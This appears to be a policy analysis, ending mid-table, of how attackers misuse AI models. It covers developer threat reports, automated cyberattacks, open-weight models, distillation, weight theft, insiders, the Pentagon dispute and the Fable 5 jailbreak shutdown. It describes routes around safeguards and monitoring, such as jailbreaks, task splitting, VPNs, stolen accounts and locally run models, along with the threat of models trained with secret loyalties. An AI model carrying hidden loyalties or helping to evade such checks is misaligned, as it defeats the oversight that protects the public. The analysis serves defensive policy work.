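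Google's September 2026 report matches Anthropic's on the main points. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal group that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run an operation that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) lists state-backed groups that used AI, including a Chinese group that used Gemini at stages from early intelligence gathering to propaganda, an Iranian group that used it to find email addresses and translate lures, and a North Korean group that used AI to support cryptocurrency theft. Google disables the accounts of such groups when it identifies them.

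Google and Anthropic differed somewhat on how independently AI was working. In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. A Chinese espionage group had tried to design one with Gemini's help and was still trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts and other assets. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as an attack carried out largely without human intervention. The two accounts are compatible because people still had to approve GTG-1002's important steps.

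Google's position changed in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update repaired, wrote a program to exploit it and ran the attack. The victims included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes no person took part in any stage of the intrusion, but someone still had to install the system and supply keys for the AI models it used. Google did not name a group or state. It inferred from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian.

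The automated system was fast but left obvious traces. These would be a serious problem for a spy service that hopes to read a ministry's email for years. A criminal who wants to steal data before a company installs its updates may not care, since the theft is over by the time anyone reads the logs. Full automation therefore helps the criminal more than the spy service, at least until the systems leave fewer traces.

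Otto also reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws under attack in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with it. AI also doesn't always produce something useful. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

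OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

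The Russian operation made little use of ChatGPT for its public work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used it mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by its unwitting employees, although the operators did use the model to make fake leaked documents. OpenAI nonetheless rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, so an operation's severity is evidently a poor guide to how much the model contributed to it.

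A refusal would have done little to stop this. Writing a progress report for one's boss is a very ordinary use of a chatbot, and the request need not contain anything harmful. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, commercial services that hide a user's location. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that another set of Russian accounts had also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, in order to promote a dubious think tank. A VPN subscription costs a few dollars a month, which is negligible even for an amateur.

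Criminals also use ChatGPT for ordinary office work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a scam centre in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and fake-police scams. OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations.

Google similarly saw propagandists translate, write and create false identities faster, but it saw no large increase in what influence operations could achieve, according to Mitchell. The records therefore show larger gains in hacking than in propaganda. One reason may be that hackers find out sooner whether something worked. Fluent text is also not enough to change a country's opinion of Ukraine.

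### The cases that go unrecorded

A developer's published cases include only the operations it detected and then decided to publish. Suppose attackers run 1,000 operations on a service in a year, the developer detects 20% of them, and it publishes 5% of those it detects. Outsiders learn of ten. If detection improves to 40% the next year and nothing else changes, they learn of 20, and misuse seems to have doubled. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing both percentages.

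Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Martin points out that the report gives no overall figures on how much misuse the company detects. It does describe individual campaigns in more depth than OpenAI's similar reports, and it gives security teams technical signs to look for. The cases can't show what share of attackers are states, or whether the average attacker gains anything from AI.

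Companies also have mixed motives for publishing. A detailed report advertises a company's vigilance, but it can also link its product to a Russian spy group. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that press coverage may omit that the public knows of these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He argued that companies will stop publishing if nobody encourages or requires them to. A developer that reports no misuse may have safe models, but it may also have poor detection or be withholding its findings out of legal caution.

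The first filter is harder to assess because it depends on what attackers do to avoid notice. Anthropic says it can see only the use of Claude. If an attacker splits a project between Claude and two other companies' models, each company sees only part of it, and none of them can see work done entirely on private machines. According to SiliconANGLE, Google found signs that a China-linked group that had spied on North American medical and military research for years was running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its requests away from the monitoring on commercial services. The automated system Google described in November also combined leading models with locally run ones.

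The published record overrepresents people who were willing to use a monitored service and were conspicuous enough for the service to catch them. It also leaves out anyone who has found a good jailbreak and is saving it for later. The known cases may have lasted longer than usual, because a long operation gives a developer more chances to notice it and makes a more interesting report. But the figures also exclude the most successful operations, which nobody has detected.

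Even with these gaps, a single well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 show that state-linked groups have used commercial models for live espionage despite safeguards, and the hacktivist case shows that one person could keep a campaign going for a month on stolen keys. The records are much weaker evidence of how common such operations are or what would have happened without AI.

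That last weakness affects Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions, among other cases, two Chinese undergraduates who ran automated research into software flaws. Their group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated systems identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. That is impressive for students, but they weren't beginners. Both were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Claude may have let them do the work of a much larger team, but to show that it replaced expertise, Anthropic would have to compare them with similar students who lacked the model, or with novices who had it.

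The cases more strongly support a narrower claim about labour. In each of the three operations, a few people using traditional methods directed work that would previously have required many more. Martin notes Anthropic's finding that phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched software flaws are still central to successful hacks. For an actor who already knows how to use these, the model mostly saves wages and time.

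### The absence of Fable and Mythos

All the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. This might be good evidence that the stronger safeguards on those models work. Anthropic says the safeguards greatly reduce what the models can do for an attacker.

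Limited availability could also explain much of it. The report covers nine months, from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was on sale for at most the last three, minus a suspension ordered by the US government. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, so there were few accounts to steal or abuse. An attacker who had spent months building an automated system around Opus would also need a reason to rebuild it around a new model.

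The absence of recorded cases is stronger evidence that Fable 5's safeguards worked if attackers normally adopt new models quickly. Suppose seven of the operations were active while Fable 5 was available, and each would have had a one in ten chance of using it if it had had ordinary safeguards. The chance that none of them would have used it is 0.9^7, or 48%, so finding no cases would be very weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If each would have had a one in two chance, the probability of no cases falls below 1%, and the safeguards would be the main explanation. The group that attacked thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model shows that some criminals badly want the newest model, but it is unknown whether most do.

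Anthropic may also have missed cases. A careful attacker who used Fable 5 only for harmless-looking pieces of a project would be hard to find. The distillation case shows that at least one group with forbidden aims got access and that Anthropic could detect it. It is weak evidence about hackers, because distillation usually takes an enormous number of requests and a hacker may need only a few.

Even if the safeguards explain the result, they may have moved misuse to other models without preventing it. GTG-20006 could steal a ministry's email with Opus, so it had little reason to pay for a jailbreak of Fable 5 if the older model was good enough. The group would still lose any capabilities that only the best model has, and that loss could be considerable in the search for new software flaws. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many of the groups it banned had first tried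 Fable 5, what they asked it for, and whether they gave up or went back to Opus.

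## Open models, copied models, stolen weights and authorised users

The Russian-linked group that used Opus to steal email depended on accounts that Anthropic could close. An actor who holds a model's weights has no account to lose, and for practical purposes the same is true of an employee with internal access or a government with the legal power to command a developer. The model's refusals matter little for these actors. How hard misuse is for them depends more on how good the available weights are, how well a company guards its own, and who can refuse a lawful order.

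### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model on public sale had first reached Kimi's score on a combined index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

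Most other estimates of the lag are longer. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in April 2026.

The choice of test may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not. No developer has trained on an attacker's own project either, so the longer figure may be the better guide.

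Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The second result is closer to the needs of the state hacking group, which wants a month of connected work, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

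An open model that is only a few months behind overall may still be completely unable to do something an attacker needs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3, the strongest open model in July, produced none.

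Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, an ability they had first seen in Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. But Z.ai's own tests support this finding. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3 on the same exploit benchmark.

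### What an open model costs to run

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals cheaply. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. Its jailbreak score therefore applies to the hosted service and is almost no help in judging a private copy.

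The remaining expense is computing. AISI compared open and closed models of similar ability on tasks that both could solve every time, using the developers' advertised prices. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for the closed Opus 4.5. Cost per task is a sound basis for comparison, but these figures don't cover an attacker's hardest problems, which the models can't solve reliably.

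Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, measured the cost of something closer to a finished harm. They had GLM-5.3 attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser in a closed test environment. It produced a working attack on all six, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and set-up.

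In the earlier cost formula, the fixed cost F is about $100,000 and the cost of each further success, c/q, is about $1,000. Six successes therefore cost roughly $17,700 each, and a hundred would cost $2,000 each. The AI developer can't cut the attacks short by closing an account, but the browser's makers can by fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed one that the latest attacks relied on, which should make further attacks harder. Cost also depends heavily on the target. The researchers spent around $100,000 on Chrome too and never succeeded. A professional hacker with RAND's $10,000 budget couldn't have paid for the research, but one who copied somebody else's set-up might need little more than $1,000 per success.

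These prices are for rented computing, which can expose a customer's secrets to other companies. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them and returned Claude's answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing camera footage of one targeted person. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency, and the relayed requests exposed live passwords. Both believed they were using a Chinese model, but Anthropic could read what they sent.

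A spy service would want its own machines. *a year to fix security*, one programmer's personal blog post, roughly estimates that the hardware for a small, fast GLM model costs $5,000 to $15,000. A small criminal group could afford that, and a state could afford it easily. Hardware for the full-sized models costs far more.

Running a finished system on private machines also prevents the developer whose model helped build it from shutting it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant, apparently working with Mali's intelligence service, who used Claude to program a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

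### Why the lag limits the actor more than the safeguard

An attacker who is refused by the best closed model can wait for an open model to catch up, so getting past the safeguard is worth no more than having the ability early. Suppose a criminal group could earn $20,000 a month from an ability that open models will have in five months. Early access is then worth at most $100,000. If a jailbreak and the accounts to use it cost $150,000, the group should already wait, and raising the cost to $1 million would not change its decision. If the lag were ten months, early access would be worth $200,000, and a cost of $150,000 would no longer deter the group.

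The safeguard determines whether an attacker gets the ability now, but how much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. For a patient actor, the lag is the firmer limit because money can't shorten it much. Even a state has to wait, unless it can steal the better model.

The benefit of the delay depends on what other people do during it. AISI calls it preparation time for defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and anyone who later runs an open model cannot exploit the ones that have been repaired. Surveillance has no equivalent of a software patch, so a government that wants to sort its citizens' messages only has to wait a few months.

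The lag could grow if some open developers stop publishing their strongest models. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, but later released them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Or the lag could shrink if open developers learn to copy closed models more efficiently.

### Copying a model through its answers

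In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence. The figures below are Anthropic's own and cover different periods.

| Alleged operator | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
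|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| SenseTime | No figure | Bought transcripts from data vendors | No figure |
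| MiniMax | No figure | Ran a reselling service through a shell company | No figure |

The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims about six Chinese firms in a US intelligence advisory. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because the evidence is in its own traffic records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That volume is conspicuous, and Anthropic noticed, but when it banned the first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Detection added to the campaign's cost but did not stop it from becoming the largest that Anthropic has measured.

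Anthropic doesn't estimate the operators' costs. At an arbitrary five cents per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.6 million and Xiaomi's 400,000 would cost $20,000. Using stolen cards and keys would reduce those amounts. The larger requirement is that operators have their own capable model to train and the computing power to train it, which rules out most criminals. Those criminals benefit later if the company that did the copying publishes its own model's weights.

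Safeguards on the original model make copying somewhat harder. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before it released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic says Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A classifier that makes a model hard to jailbreak may therefore also delay the release of a comparable open model. However, as with ordinary jailbreaks, the least protected of the leading models limits how long that delay can be.

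How much ability the copying transfers is disputed. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic gives no number. The best public measurement is still the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which answers from Claude Opus 4 closed 71% of the gap on eight chemistry tasks, but the test was narrow and used an older model.

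A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled copies perform comparably to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match it overall. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. Kimi K3 did poorly at exploits, which supports the White House's view, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason.

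Neither example establishes the effect of training on Claude's answers, because these companies also do their own research, which could explain a strong result or, if it has gaps, a weak one. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies themselves could do that at full scale.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing the weights gives an actor the leading model itself, with no lag and no capability lost in copying. The standard analysis is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights. The five classes of attacker in the opening section's table come from that paper. It pairs each class with a security level of the same number, which should probably stop most of that class's attempts.

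The first two levels call for little more than good ordinary security. Beyond that, RAND urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, harden the software staff use to work with them, and run insider-threat programmes. Against the most capable states, it recommended measures that were not yet ready for use in 2024, including specialised hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

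Security reviews reportedly placed Anthropic and OpenAI at about level three in 2026. At that level, a crime syndicate would usually fail, but a routine state operation might well succeed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* acknowledges that the stricter security introduced in May 2025 was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

Because the weights are large, one of those measures is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights occupy two terabytes and a thief can take ten gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying them takes 200 days, by which time an open model may be just as good.

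The best cost estimate for this route is therefore between $1 million, a crime syndicate's budget, and $10 million, the budget of a routine state operation. The estimate is weakly supported, because RAND's figures are expert judgements about what each kind of attacker can spend, not prices that anyone has paid for a model. If a $10 million operation has an even chance of working, the expected cost of one stolen model is $20 million. If open models are four months behind, that is $5 million for each month of lead. Only a state would pay that much for such a short lead, and it would have more reason to do so for a restricted or unreleased model, which is further ahead of open models.

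A thief risks detection mainly during the theft. Afterwards, the thief runs the model on private machines, as they would an open model. The owner may not know which copy to look for.

### Insiders and models without refusals

Companies have legitimate uses for the less restricted versions of their models that Roger discussed. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with the outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Zhu and colleagues used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training to study capability loss. A person with such access needs no jailbreak and loses no quality.

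An insider mainly risks dismissal or prison, and the size of that risk depends on whether the company records internal use and whether anybody reads the records. Requiring a second person's approval raises the risk sharply. Suppose each colleague an insider approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing to help, a 50% chance of reporting the approach, and a 40% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. The insider will find an accomplice before being reported only one time in six. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a company might get more protection from requiring a second signature than from a better classifier. This reasoning doesn't hold if the person seeking approval appoints the signatories.

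*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines that case. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could train secret loyalties into a model, which would then behave normally until it mattered, perhaps after a government or an army had adopted it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI abilities in fields such as hacking or weapons design.

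Jailbreak resistance tests would miss all three. A model with a secret loyalty might resist every jailbreak attempt by outsiders. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend binding rules for both companies and governments against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of internal use, and access for several independent parties to the strongest systems.

The argument is about future systems, and its first step is the weakest, because today's models can't replace an army and a would-be dictator would still need people to run the computers. Like other internal checks, the remedies are hardest to enforce against the leaders they are meant to restrain. Still, by the paper's analysis, a company can make misuse harder in advance by increasing the number of people who would have to cooperate.

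### Lawful orders and the Pentagon dispute

A government can sometimes get the use it wants from a model by contract or command. In 2026 the United States and Anthropic went to court over who sets the limits on such use. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

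The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander could reasonably worry about this, because a supplier that can change how a model behaves could in principle do so during an operation. But Anthropic needs that influence to keep any promise about safeguards, since a developer that gives up all control over a model after delivery can't enforce limits on its use.

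Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

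A state that takes this route faces lawsuits, publicity and perhaps a change of supplier. Refusing also harms the developer, and a rival that watched the dispute may decide that refusing is too damaging. None of this depends on how hard the public version of Claude is to jailbreak.

People disagree about whether such use would be misuse. *Addressing Misuse* treats misuse as use against the developer's wishes, and by that definition an autonomous weapon that runs on Claude over Anthropic's objection counts. It may not count if misuse means unlawful use. If misuse means harmful use, people who disagree about war and surveillance will also disagree about whether the weapon counts.

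Anthropic's own list of misuse presents the same difficulty. It includes six cases of people who used Claude to write software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Some of them may have been working for authorities that regard the work as national defence, much as the Pentagon regards its own. The biological cases are harder still, because they involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence, said of one proposed study at a military institute that Anthropic did not know whether the institute intended a weapon. A developer can enforce its terms of service in such a case, but it can't tell from the requests alone whether it has stopped a misuse.

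### The routes compared

The costs below come from automated searches, expert hours, advertised prices and estimated budgets, so they give only a rough order. The entries on detection are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Route | Entry cost | Quality of model obtained | Chance of detection | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | $58 for the weakest leading model tested; above $14,200 or several expert hours for stronger ones | Leading model, with a small loss on questions and perhaps a larger one on agent work | Grows with the volume of work | Amateurs for weak models; skilled professionals and above for strong ones |
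| Task splitting | Ordinary fees, plus knowledge of the field | Leading model, for the parts that look harmless | Low per request, higher over a long project | Anyone with the expertise |
| Stolen or false accounts | From a few dollars to the price of a working key | Whatever the account's owner may use, safeguards included | Moderate; lower when mixed with the owner's traffic | Amateurs and above |
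| Open-weight model | About $0.30 to $6 per routine hacking task; $5,000 to $15,000 for hardware to run a small model | Roughly three to ten months behind, without refusals | Very low on private machines | Professional hackers and above |
| Distillation | Hundreds of thousands to over 100 million exchanges, plus training | Better than before, by a disputed amount; safeguards don't carry over | High, though bans may come late | AI companies and states |
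| Stolen weights | Probably $1 million to $10 million per attempt at current security | The leading model itself, without refusals after retraining | Moderate during the theft, very low afterwards | States |
| Insider access | Little money; the risk of dismissal and prison | Leading model, possibly without refusals | Depends on internal records and second approvals | Employees and whoever recruits them |
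| Authorised use | A contract or legal power, and possibly a lawsuit | Leading model, with whatever limits the developer can defend | Little to detect; exposure comes through courts, staff or the press | Governments and company leaders |

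## The Fable 5 shutdown and the dispute over how much a jailbreak matters

A jailbreak helps an attacker only to the extent that it adds to what they can already do by other means. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 added, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, a week after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test case.

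Before the launch, government, outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They found some jailbreaks, but Anthropic says none was universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

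Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then got the public model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior officials on 11 June. He telephoned one of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

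Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused.

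The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use. British hospitals and researchers, whom the MP Al Carns named among the model's users, lost access to it, while attackers could still use every other model they had been using, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

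### What the bypass obtained

Anthropic had sent Amazon's research paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She wrote in her company's report, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. The researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 repaired the code, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this routine defensive work, and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

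Officials gave Fox Business a far more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

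Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentioned this in its 30 June account but not in its statement on the day of the order. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's own models.

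That detail supports both sides. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so an official could fairly say that a safeguard had failed, and Anthropic could fairly reply that the failure gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The Kimi result is most relevant to sophisticated actors, because a spy service could run that model on its own machines.

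But testing the technique on flaws that weak models can find does not show whether it would also unlock abilities that only the strongest model has. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos stood out for finding several flaws by itself and chaining them into an attack, and that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Settling the question would require trying Amazon's technique on flaws that GPT-5.5 and Kimi cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, though it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. The government's order gave no details to support the opposite conclusion.

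Much of the disagreement over the shutdown is about how likely a narrow bypass would be to turn into a broad one. Suppose a broad bypass would let attackers do $10 billion of damage before anyone closed it. An official who put the chance at 5% would value prevention at $500 million and might accept a drastic measure. At 0.1%, prevention would be worth $10 million, which is little compared with the loss of a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

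CAISI, the government's testing centre, later examined both the launch safeguards and Anthropic's revised version. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its agreement counts against the claim that six companies had opened everything. But the wording is Anthropic's, and assessing the safeguards as a whole doesn't establish how serious the Amazon finding was.

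About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the signers already used other models for this work. Moussouris, who signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence about whether other models can do the same work than about the bypass.

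The administration did not accept that the substitutes were equivalent. An official told Axios, in remarks that Nolan quotes, that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that restrictions on exporting the strongest models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules, and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had driven this one. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, which fits a concern about capability better than a grudge against one company.

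### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a limited set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

The government lifted the controls without conceding that the jailbreak had been minor. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, in its letter, based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with officials on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. The department also cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

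The fix also inconveniences honest users. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. If it wrongly blocked one extra request in a hundred, a programmer who sends 200 a day would have two more blocked each day. Fable 5 tells the user about the block and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to defend themselves using only the tasks the public model allows.

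Handing requests over to Opus 4.8 also limits what the fix achieves. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration. If an attacker repeated Amazon's work after 1 July and the new classifier blocked Fable 5's answer, the attacker could therefore still get the same flaws from Opus 4.8. The classifier protects people only if some version of the technique would have obtained more from Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 can supply, and Anthropic had denied that it would.

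A developer can narrow a wide safety margin later, as Anthropic did in August when it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. But narrowing the margin takes time and evidence, and Anthropic had less than three weeks to satisfy the government's concerns about hacking.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to resolve because the two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic outlined one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), on 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The scale, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores a jailbreak on four axes.

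| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
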